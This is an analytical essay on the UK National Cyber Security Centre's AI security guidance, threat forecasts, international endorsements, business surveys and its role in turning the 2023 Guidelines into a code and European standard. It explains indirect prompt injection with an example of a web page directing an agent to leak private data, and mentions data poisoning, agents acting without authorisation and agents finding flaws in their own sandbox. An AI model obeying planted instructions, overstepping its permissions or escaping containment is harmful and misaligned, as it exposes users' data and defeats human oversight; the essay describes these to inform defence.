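# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's AI security work: influence and criticisms

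## What does the NCSC do about AI, and what authority does it have?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK government's technical authority on cyber security. It opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect British ones. Its staff advise ministers, companies and the public on keeping computer systems safe, and help when a serious attack succeeds. Since 2022 they have also published guidance on the security of artificial intelligence. Agencies from 17 other countries have endorsed the best-known piece, but the guidance is not legally binding, so the NCSC's influence is hard to measure and easy to overstate.

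### An adviser, not a regulator

Unlike a regulator, the NCSC cannot inspect a company, order it to change something or fine it for refusing. Its advice gains legal force only when a body with powers of its own adopts it. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, for instance, the energy regulator Ofgem can fine an electricity company up to £17 million for failing to manage its cyber risks. The NCSC wrote the Cyber Assessment Framework, which regulators use to judge such companies, and it will help the company after a breach, but Ofgem decides whether to fine it.

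Most of the agency's work is practical. In the year to August 2026, its incident team received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Its Early Warning service also alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of possible break-ins to their systems. The NCSC runs schemes that assure products and services, so that buyers do not have to rely on vendors' own security claims, and it backs Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protections.

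The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so its analysts can combine classified intelligence with information from companies and researchers. This gives its warnings more weight than a consultancy's would have, but it also means that outsiders cannot check part of the evidence.

The NCSC has to ask ministers for any binding rule it wants. It did so in 2025, when it publicly called for a "strategic policy agenda" after efforts to deal with insecure technology had stalled (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

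### Two lines of work on AI

The NCSC works to protect AI systems from attack and to protect everyone from attackers who use AI, two tasks that call for different defences.

Prompt injection is the standard example of an attack on an AI system. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to read as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are commands. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes a web page containing instructions for an AI agent (a system that uses tools and takes actions itself to pursue a goal) to include private data in the next web address it visits. If an employee asks the agent to read the page, the agent follows those instructions and sends the data to whoever controls that address. The attack works even if the agent has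 no permission to change or delete anything. Security people call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the instructions in material the system will read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types them into the system.

The other line of work deals with attackers who use AI. For example, a criminal who writes poor English and wants a company's passwords can have a chatbot write a fluent email that appears to come from the company's IT department, without the spelling mistakes that used to give such messages away. The company may own no AI itself. Better login protection would help it, but securing AI models would not.

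### The principles and the Guidelines

The NCSC's first substantial guidance on AI was a set of machine learning security principles, published in 2022 for people who build, deploy or run systems that learn from data. In a revised edition, *Machine learning principles* covers a system's design, development, deployment, operation and end of life. Much of the advice concerns weaknesses that ordinary software does not have. An attacker can corrupt training data so that a model misbehaves when given a particular input, or query a model repeatedly until its answers reveal its training data. The NCSC also tells developers to think before disclosing which public model they built on, because an attacker can practise on that model first.

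The agency acknowledged that nobody can guarantee complete security and that existing defences have significant limitations. It offered no checklist or way to grade a system. It also left out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a large omission now that developers use it heavily on their leading models.

The 2023 Guidelines had a much bigger launch. The NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published them with 21 other agencies on 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W of the NCSC presented them as applying "secure by design", the principle that makers should build security in from the start and carry most of the burden.

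The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* are for "providers" of AI systems, mainly firms that build on a model hosted by themselves or someone else. They are meant as much for a bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model as for the company that trained it. Above all, the NCSC wants providers to take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain, because users usually cannot see enough of a system to judge its risks. Providers should make the safest setting the default. Where they cannot remove a risk, they should tell customers about it and advise them on how to use the product safely.

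The detail follows four stages of a system's life:

| Stage | What the NCSC asks of providers |
|---|---|
| Secure design | Decide whether the task needs AI at all; work out who might attack the system and how; treat other people's models as untrusted code; restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger |
| Secure development | Hold suppliers to the provider's own standards; keep track of models, data, prompts and logs; document how each came about |
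| Secure deployment | Protect models and the computers they run on; prepare for incidents; release models responsibly |
| Secure operation and maintenance | Log and monitor what the system does; manage updates; share what goes wrong with others |

Nearly all of this is sound engineering, and much of it predates AI. The restriction on actions matters most for prompt injection. It limits what the model can do if it follows hostile text, though it does not stop that text from reaching the model.

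The NCSC worded its recommendations as an adviser would. It phrased them as descriptions of a well-run organisation ("You document...", "You are confident that...") and set no test for whether a reader matches the description. Its press release, *UK develops new global guidelines AI security*, used the phrase "suggested behaviours". The NCSC and its partners supplied the guidelines "as is" and disclaimed liability for harm from their use.

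### The threat assessments of 2024 and 2025

NCSC analysts also forecast what attackers will do with AI. They use a fixed set of phrases from the UK intelligence community, each of which stands for a range of probability. "Almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75% and "unlikely" 25–35%. "Realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%, which is lower than it sounds.

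The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years and expressly excluded threats to AI systems. Its main judgement was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, though unevenly. The NCSC expected unskilled criminals, starting from a low base, to gain most in deceptive emails and similar tricks. It expected AI to give all attackers little or no help in moving through a network after breaking in. Sophisticated uses of AI were highly likely to remain limited to attackers with good data, expertise and money. The paper stated that these judgements assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the period.

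The May 2025 assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, was more worried. Analysts now expected the biggest development to come from AI that helps attackers to find and exploit flaws in software. Three of their judgements are worth setting out:

- A divide would almost certainly open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not.
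- If defences lagged or stood still, there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.
- Advanced attacks that AI carries out from end to end, with no skilled human involved, were unlikely before 2027.

The analysts also connected the two lines of work. They judged that AI's spread through British companies and infrastructure almost certainly gave attackers more to target, and named prompt injection as one method of attack.

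### Agents and the publications of 2026

By 2026 the NCSC had to deal with AI agents that can do damage when no attacker is involved, a problem that fits neither line neatly. In May it co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with partners in Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems had done things nobody had authorised, the NCSC added its own interim guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that formal guidance would eventually replace the interim guidance.

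The NCSC wants organisations to start by asking how much freedom an agent needs. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* sets out the agency's three levels of human involvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each action before the agent takes it. With a human *on* the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody reviews what the agent does. The more freedom an organisation grants, the more it has to rely on technical barriers. The NCSC recommends running every agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what the agent can reach. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and its operators must be able to "pull the plug" at once.

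The agency also told organisations not to rely on written instructions to the agent or on safeguards the developer has built into the model. This is the most useful part of the guidance. Prompt injection works by overriding instructions, so adding more of them is a weak remedy, while a network block still applies after an injection succeeds. Even so, the NCSC acknowledged that a capable agent might find a flaw in its own sandbox.

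Two shorter publications followed. In October the NCSC added an AI chapter to its research problem book, a collection of open questions for researchers. By publishing these questions, the NCSC acknowledges that some of the advice people want from it does not exist yet.

On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a post by Peter Haigh. He was responding to a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had built a simulated company network without planting any route in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two recent models nevertheless completed the attack in every run that finished. The network had no security team to respond, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The NCSC cautioned against concluding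 that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, and it told organisations to take whatever they could off the internet and patch the rest within hours.

### How the forecasts fared

The evidence for judging these forecasts comes mostly from the NCSC itself, so any verdict is provisional. Its least dramatic forecast, that attackers would use AI to do familiar things faster, has held up best. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available software and cheap, capable models. This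 also supports its 2025 judgement that such tools would spread to more people.

The forecast of more attacks is harder to check. The first assessment covered the two years to January 2026. That September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The "marked rise" came later and concerns only attacks that used AI, not attacks overall. The NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents fell from 204 in the year to August 2025 to 80 in the following year. This does not refute the forecast, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI, but a rise judged at least 95% likely should have been easier to detect.

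The 2025 judgement on fully automated attacks looks weakest. AISI's test does not disprove it, because the test involved breaking into an undefended simulation, not an advanced attack on a live target, and an event judged "unlikely" (a 25–35% probability) will sometimes happen. Still, few analysts would choose "unlikely" today. KBY Technologies also reported the NCSC's warning that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date, which would include the agency's own May 2025 assessment.

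The NCSC has repeatedly warned of a coming divide between strong and weak systems, but has done less to measure it. It has also been inconsistent about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI favours attackers for now. Six weeks later, the agency's annual review said the "structural advantage" would stay with defenders, given investment and clear direction. Both claims can be true over different periods, but a company deciding what to spend next year needs to know which one will apply then.

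A third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the forecasts to 2028. The agency thinks it highly likely that attackers will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by then, a forecast specific enough to check.

### Four levels of influence

A good forecast or sensible guideline may change nothing. To judge what the NCSC's work has achieved, it helps to separate four things that people often group together as "adoption". I use the advice to restrict what an AI agent can access as an example.

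*Endorsement* means that another organisation has publicly backed the advice. For example, a foreign agency might co-seal the NCSC's document, which means adding its own name and logo. Endorsement takes little effort and does not oblige anyone to do anything.

*Incorporation* means that someone has written the advice into a text of their own, such as a code of practice, technical standard, contract or law. This matters more if the text is binding, as a contract is for the supplier who signs it, than if it is another voluntary code.

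*Implementation* means that an organisation does what the advice recommends, as when a bank's engineers configure its agent to connect only to approved addresses. Evidence of implementation has to come from inspections, tests or at least surveys, because a company's statement that it supports the Guidelines is only an endorsement.

*Demonstrated effect* means that someone has shown a reduction in harm. For example, a tester might plant hostile text in a web page and find that the bank's agent, which leaked customer records before the change, now leaks nothing. To show an effect across the country, a researcher would need to compare organisations that follow the advice with similar ones that do not. Even then, the advice might not be the cause, since a competent engineer could have blocked those connections without reading the NCSC's guidance.

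## Who has taken up the guidance?

The NCSC's guidance has many endorsements, which are the easiest kind of uptake to trace because agencies put their names on the documents they endorse. There is much less evidence that organisations have changed their practices, and the government's surveys have not measured whether anyone follows the 2023 Guidelines.

### The agencies that co-sealed the Guidelines

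Twenty-three agencies and ministries from 18 countries endorsed the 2023 Guidelines. The United States had three: CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI. Estonia, Japan and Poland each had two. The NCSC was the only British agency, and Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Singapore and South Korea also had one each. In the launch announcement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, NCSC officials pointed out that the list included every member of the G7 and countries from the Global South. They also described the Guidelines as the first of their kind "to be agreed globally", which is somewhat overstated given that only 18 countries were represented.

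The breadth has some practical value because a company that sells the same AI product in Germany, Japan and Singapore gets one set of advice backed by all three national authorities. But co-sealing the Guidelines did not commit any agency to further action, such as turning the advice into law, checking whether companies follow it or applying it to its own systems. CISA (2023) presented the Guidelines as recommendations that complemented the voluntary commitments AI companies had made in the United States. In its announcement, the NCSC called the agencies "signatories", which wrongly suggests a treaty.

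China, India and the European Union's own institutions did not endorse the Guidelines, although six EU member states did. Paul Brucciani of the security company WithSecure called the EU "a notable absentee" in Computer Weekly. Earlier the same month, all three had joined the UK in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a diplomatic statement on AI risks. China's absence probably matters most, because Chinese companies make models that firms elsewhere build on. Australia's cyber agency hosts a Simplified Chinese translation of the Guidelines, the NCSC and CISA's *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024), which lets more engineers read the advice but does not mean that Beijing endorses it.

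### What the companies did

The NCSC thanked 17 organisations for contributing to the Guidelines. Eleven are companies or parts of companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The other six are research bodies such as RAND and the Alan Turing Institute.

Press coverage overstated companies' involvement in the Guidelines. Brucciani called Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI "signatories", but no company signed the Guidelines. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* named Amazon as a contributor, although Amazon is not in the acknowledgements. The acknowledgements do not list what each contributor supplied or commit any contributor to following the Guidelines.

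The companies' involvement also makes influence harder to judge. If OpenAI's security practices closely match the Guidelines, the NCSC may have influenced OpenAI, or OpenAI may have told the NCSC what it was already doing. A developer could show more commitment by citing the Guidelines in its own security policy, which would count as incorporating them but not yet as implementing them.

### Later guidance from abroad

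Foreign agencies have since published much advice on AI that resembles the NCSC's, but this is weak evidence of its influence because these agencies study the same attacks and often write together. In April 2024 American agencies and their partners issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, and in May 2025 they issued joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. The NCSC put its name to both, so neither shows foreign agencies adopting British advice independently.

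The UK government also refers readers to guidance from abroad. Its *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which accompanies a voluntary code for AI developers and users, recommends the 2023 Guidelines, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* and Singapore's guidelines on securing AI systems as further reading. Listing these documents together does not show that any of them drew on another.

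The most prominent later document came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States. On 22 June 2026 six agency heads, including the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, signed the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They warned business leaders that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, would transform both attack and defence within months. They asked leaders to do five things:

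- disconnect systems that do not need to be online
- install security updates faster
- deal with software that its maker no longer supports
- tighten control over who can access critical systems
- rehearse for a breach

They also wrote that secure by design "must become standard practice – not an aspiration".

The NCSC's chief executive was among the agency heads who signed the statement, but they cited no earlier guidance, from the NCSC or anyone else, and acknowledged that the actions they recommended "are not new". Most of their advice concerns attackers who use AI, so a company could follow all five points and still run a chatbot that leaks customer records when someone plants instructions in a web page.

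New Zealand's guidance is a better test because one agency, also called the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ here), wrote it for its own country. NCSC-NZ published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* in April 2026, after Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model could find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks. The guidance gives senior leaders questions to put to their security teams, such as how they would cope if they had to install updates more often. For detail, it refers them to New Zealand's own minimum standards and information security manual, not to any British guidance.

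Two months later, NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026) advised organisations using AI to search their code for flaws to run it in a sandbox, preferably in a test environment, and to give it only the permissions it needs. The British NCSC's interim guidance said almost the same about AI agents, but it came out in August, too late for New Zealand to have copied it. A more likely link is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian-led guidance of May 2026, which NCSC-NZ recommends to its readers. The British NCSC helped to write that document, but so did New Zealand.

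### The financial regulators

In May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury referred the firms they oversee to the NCSC in a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. According to the statement, current models can already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. The three bodies told firms to make sure their boards understand the risk, to be able to repair large numbers of software flaws quickly, and to control the risks from suppliers and open-source software. They also told firms to keep up with publications from the NCSC, "the UK's technical cyber authority", and linked to its practical guidance on frontier AI.

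In a note at the end, however, the authorities wrote that they did not intend "to introduce new expectations" and were only bringing existing messages together. Firms must still obey the regulators' operational resilience rules, which require them to keep important services running through disruption, but the NCSC's guidance did not become part of those rules. Energy regulators go further by using the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework to assess the companies they oversee.

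The statement may still change behaviour. If a bank ignored the NCSC's advice and then suffered a breach, its supervisor could point out that the regulators had recommended that advice by name. Any such effect would mostly be on banks' defences against attackers who use AI, not on the security of their own models. The NCSC was also still working out what firms needed. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, reported that the agency was running a survey to inform further guidance on frontier AI.

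### How many businesses know the NCSC's guidance?

The best evidence on ordinary organisations is the annual survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. It chose them at random, excluding sole traders, and weighted the results to represent UK businesses and charities.

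Ipsos asked half of the businesses where they had "sought information, advice or guidance" on cyber threats in the past 12 months. Nearly all answered by telephone, and the interviewers did not suggest answers. Only 1% named the NCSC, while 27% named an outside consultant or IT provider. DSIT acknowledges that unprompted questions like this understate awareness, because people often forget specific campaigns or guides until someone mentions them. Some consultants may also pass on the NCSC's advice without the client knowing where it came from.

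More businesses recognised government schemes and guidance when Ipsos read out their names and asked the other half of the sample which they had heard of:

| Scheme or guidance | All businesses | Large businesses (250 or more staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Aware campaign | 30% | 60% |
| Software Security Code of Practice | 22% | 51% |
| 10 Steps to Cyber Security | 17% | 49% |
| Cyber Essentials | 17% | 64% |
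| Cyber Governance Code of Practice | 16% | 51% |

Ipsos also asked about NCSC guides for particular audiences. Only 13% of businesses with fewer than 50 staff had heard of the NCSC's Small Business Guides, and 36% of large businesses knew of its toolkit for boards. The figures for large businesses are less reliable because few of them took part.

None of this guidance is specifically about AI. The questionnaire in DSIT's technical report lists a dozen schemes, guides and services, but it does not include the 2023 Guidelines or the AI Code of Practice, the voluntary code that the government published in January 2025. The survey, the country's main one on cyber security, therefore cannot show how many businesses have heard of either.

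Businesses that are aware of guidance often do not act on it. Of those that recognised at least one item on the list, 38% said they had changed something as a result, while 46% said they had done nothing, up from 39% a year earlier. Since 58% of businesses recognised at least one item, about 22% of all businesses reported a change. Counting the businesses aware of the AI guidance would probably overstate its effect in the same way.

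### How many have security practices for AI?

In the same survey, Ipsos asked about AI for the first time. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. It then asked these businesses whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place" to manage the risks of using AI. Only 24% said yes, and 31% had no plans to introduce any. DSIT describes a further 38% as planning to introduce them within a year, but these businesses said only that they "may" do so.

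The 24% is hard to interpret. The group includes businesses that were only thinking about AI and had little reason to secure it yet, so the share among users could be higher. The question also covers very different practices. A law firm that tells staff not to paste client files into ChatGPT could answer yes, and so could a bank that runs every agent in a sandbox. A company that restricts what all of its software can access, including AI, might answer no because it has no practice specific to AI.

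Ipsos also interviewed 44 organisations at greater length in October and November 2025. A large travel business said that the government "needs to establish a standard [AI] framework". The government had published its AI Code of Practice nine months earlier, though the business may have wanted something broader than security rules.

An earlier survey, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), focused on businesses that used AI or planned to. IFF Research interviewed 350 of them between 10 January and 13 February 2024. Of the 239 already using AI, 47% had no security practices specifically for it and 13% were unsure, which leaves about 40% that had some. The difference between this figure and the later 24% does not show that practice got worse, because IFF Research chose sectors where AI was likely to be common or an attack would do most harm, interviewed a disproportionate number of medium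 and large businesses, and did not weight the results. Only 3% of the businesses it called completed an interview.

IFF Research also asked businesses in that survey whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products. DSIT reports that 39% said no and 33% were unsure. The 2023 Guidelines recommend that providers carry most of the security burden, but providers have less commercial reason to follow them if most customers do not ask for secure products. The interviews took place only weeks after the Guidelines came out, however, and customers may have become more demanding since.

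Awareness is much higher among companies that sell AI security services. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 50 of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). When prompted, 92% said they knew of the AI Code of Practice, and 86% knew of the technical standard that the European standards body ETSI developed from it. Half said they referred to the documents when creating or selling services. This suggests that official advice can reach businesses that haven't read it through the specialists they hire.

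But these 50 companies sell security to AI developers and users, so their answers cannot be treated as the developers' own. They also have a commercial reason to know the documents, since they can help clients follow a new code. The sample is not statistically representative, and companies that follow government policy closely may have been more willing to take part.

None of these surveys measured compliance with the 2023 Guidelines. At the launch, the NCSC and CISA promised regular reviews and invited feedback on how organisations had implemented the Guidelines, but voluntary feedback cannot show what share of AI providers follow them. To find that out, a researcher would have to turn phrases such as "You are confident that..." into pass-or-fail checks and inspect a sample of providers' systems. The researcher would also need to know when each practice began, because some providers may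 have adopted practices such as logging their models' behaviour before the Guidelines came out in November 2023.

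## How far has the NCSC shaped UK policy, and where does it stand in the turn from AI safety to AI security?

The NCSC has influenced British AI policy most clearly through the wording of its 2023 Guidelines. Between May 2024 and December 2025, DSIT turned them into a national code of practice, and ETSI turned the code into a European standard. In the same period, ministers switched from talking about AI safety to talking about AI security. This switch gave the NCSC more to do, but there is little sign that the NCSC caused it.

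### From the Guidelines to a European standard

DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which opened on 15 May 2024, contained a draft voluntary code and a plan to have ETSI develop it into a global standard. Officials wrote that they had based the draft on the 2023 Guidelines. Eight of its twelve principles use section headings from the Guidelines word for word, including "Secure your supply chain" and "Monitor your system's behaviour".

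DSIT's main addition was to specify who is responsible for each principle. The Guidelines address an unspecified "you". The draft assigned each principle to developers (who create an AI system), system operators (who put it to use) or whoever controls its data. One organisation can have several of these roles. Under the final code, a bank that adapts another company's model for its own chatbot is both a developer and a system operator.

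The consultation closed on 9 August 2024 with 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 80% of the 116 who answered the main question supported the plan and 11% opposed it. Support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. But respondents chose to take part, and many were trade bodies answering for all their members, so these figures do not measure the share of AI companies that wanted the code.

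Some opponents thought the world did not need another standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. DSIT kept to its plan, citing the level of support for it. But only 45% of respondents thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, which DSIT described as "a majority". DSIT still commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos of the software company Kainos, and NCSC and DSIT officials reviewed every version.

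DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Its thirteenth principle covers the safe disposal of data and models, which the NCSC's older machine learning principles also cover. ETSI published its version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. After a three-month approval procedure, it adopted a revised version on 8 December as a full European standard, EN 304 223. This gave the text more weight, because national standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard.

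The ETSI standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites the 2023 Guidelines beside seven of its 13 principles. It also still contains a sentence about what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers, which makes sense only in the British original.

### How "should" became "shall"

The section of the Guidelines titled "Document your data, models and prompts" shows how the wording changed. Developers need this documentation so that, if someone reports that an attacker has planted false material on a website, they can check whether their model was trained on that site.

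A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. A bank that downloads a model can calculate its hash and compare it with the one the developer published. If the two differ, the bank does not have the developer's original file.

| Text | Keeping records | Cryptographic hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Guidelines | "You document" how models, datasets and system prompts came about and how you manage them | One of the things to record |
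| Draft code, May 2024 | Developers "shall" keep an audit trail of the model's design | Developers "should" record them |
| AI Code of Practice, January 2025 | Developers "shall" keep an audit trail of the system's design and record where public training data came from | Developers "shall" release them for any model components they share |
| EN 304 223, December 2025 | As in the code | As in the code |

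In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. DSIT used both words but defined "shall" as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". A company therefore has to meet every "shall" to follow the code, but no law requires it to follow the code at all.

DSIT said it strengthened the wording on hashes because consultation respondents had argued that developers should release them so that others could check components. The NCSC had already given almost the same advice in another section of the Guidelines, where it told providers to "compute and share" hashes as soon as they had trained a model. DSIT had left this advice out of its draft, and the respondents in effect restored it.

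Other parts of the section stayed weak. The code only recommends that developers record a model's guardrails and the ways it might fail, so a developer can meet every "shall" in this principle without recording either. Still, each "shall" is definite enough for an assessor to check, and ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, explains how. A buyer could also write EN 304 223 into a contract.

### What would have happened without the NCSC?

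This is incorporation in the sense set out earlier, and the evidence for it is strong. The NCSC wrote the text that DSIT started from, helped review the implementation guide and worked closely with DSIT on the submission to ETSI. But it was DSIT that decided to write a code, keep it voluntary and take it to ETSI.

DSIT might well have written an AI code anyway. The government had published a security code for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018 and later made security requirements for such products compulsory, so it had a method to reuse. The AI security company Mindgard also reviewed the field for DSIT and found 67 sources with 45 distinct recommendations, many of which overlapped. DSIT could probably have written a code with similar content without the Guidelines. The NCSC more likely influenced the code's structure and timing, since DSIT had a full draft less than six months after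 the Guidelines came out.

### The AI Safety Institute's new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government had set up in November 2023, would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as AI's use in making chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and would have a new criminal misuse team working with the Home Office.

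Kyle also said that AISI's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, the new name mostly described what AISI was already doing. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that other parts of DSIT were dealing with bias. His examples were a scheme to support technical and social remedies for discrimination, and work on AI assurance, or ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy.

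The timing of the renaming suggests a diplomatic motive. Days earlier, the UK and the US both refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the refusal and the renaming as a move away from AI safety and towards American priorities. The US renamed its institute in June, four months after the UK, so Kyle was not copying an American name, but he may have anticipated what the US government wanted.

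The NCSC had a small part in the announcement. The government said AISI would work with the national security community, "including building on the expertise" of the NCSC. It announced no joint team, budget or formal agreement between AISI and the NCSC. AISI's arrangements with the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory were more specific. Neither the announcement nor Kyle's letter suggests that the NCSC had asked for the new name.

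Ministers also said AISI would work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership announced in November 2024. Maggiani, writing for Defence Online, described LASR as part of the government's wider effort to improve cyber defences and grow the economy. Kyle's letter lists both LASR and the NCSC as bodies that AISI works with, but it defines no role for either AISI or the NCSC inside the laboratory, so it is hard to credit either of them with what LASR achieves.

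### Testing and advice in 2026

By 2026 AISI and the NCSC had roughly divided the work between them, with AISI testing what models can do and the NCSC telling organisations how to respond. AISI had recently shown that AI agents were making rapid progress on realistic attacks, and in March the two bodies wrote a joint post about defence for the NCSC's website. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses of AI they recommended: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

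The open letter that ministers sent to business leaders in April followed the same pattern. AISI had found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially better at attacking systems than any model it had tested before, and that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) summarises the accompanying advice, which was for boards to use the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice, get the Cyber Essentials certificate, follow the NCSC's guidance and sign up for its Early Warning service.

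All this advice predated Mythos, and businesses would probably have received the same list if AISI's results had been much less alarming. It may still have been the right list, because the NCSC reported in November that attackers using AI were exploiting familiar weaknesses. But the urgency came from a new model's release and AISI's tests, and the NCSC's influence lay in having schemes ready for ministers to recommend. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, was more hopeful, writing in a companion post quoted by The Record that AI's ability to find flaws "can ultimately be a good thing for our cyber security".

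The next joint task for the NCSC and AISI is harder. On 12 October the government announced that they were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident of this kind could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The two bodies have complementary experience, but neither has much practice with incidents that have no human attacker.

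Policy was again reacting to events. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it "likely, if not inevitable" that the UK would suffer a major attack like the recent breach of Australian healthcare systems (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

### What the government pilots found

The NCSC has also helped the government use frontier AI on its own systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs with DSIT, led a pilot in which teams met weekly to search departments' public code for flaws. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how one team passed code through six AI stages, each challenging the previous stage's result. A person then checked everything the system flagged.

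In a month, teams from nine government organisations made 407 findings. One of the most serious was a flaw in the code behind an important digital service. An outsider could have posted a specially written comment on a proposed change to run commands on the machine that processed it, and perhaps stolen the passwords stored there. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

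The AI models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, not counting the time staff spent checking the results. This is a large omission, because the teams reported that agents found possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them.

In October the Cabinet Office announced that this pilot and a second one had "identified and addressed over 1,000 vulnerabilities", but later in the announcement it called them "potential" vulnerabilities, which is more accurate. Some of the 407 findings were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had contained by other means, so the total is not a count of holes that an attacker could have used.

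Even so, the first pilot comes closer to a demonstrated effect than anything else in the NCSC's AI work, because attackers can no longer use certain serious flaws. This result came from a search by people and AI models, not from the NCSC's published guidance. The teams did not report how many of the flaws an ordinary security review would have found.

The NCSC is now doing more of this operational work. Futurescot reported that the NCSC had joined DSIT in an initiative to use frontier AI to find and respond to cyber risks across the country. Ministers control much of the money, and in April they promised £90 million over three years for cyber resilience through existing DSIT and NCSC schemes.

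### Does a focus on security leave too much out?

Critics of AISI's new name argued that it left the public less protected from harms not caused by attackers. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, made the fullest case. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that governments must deal with national security threats but said they also needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from AISI's remit, and said the government had promised to tackle a wider range of harms through AISI.

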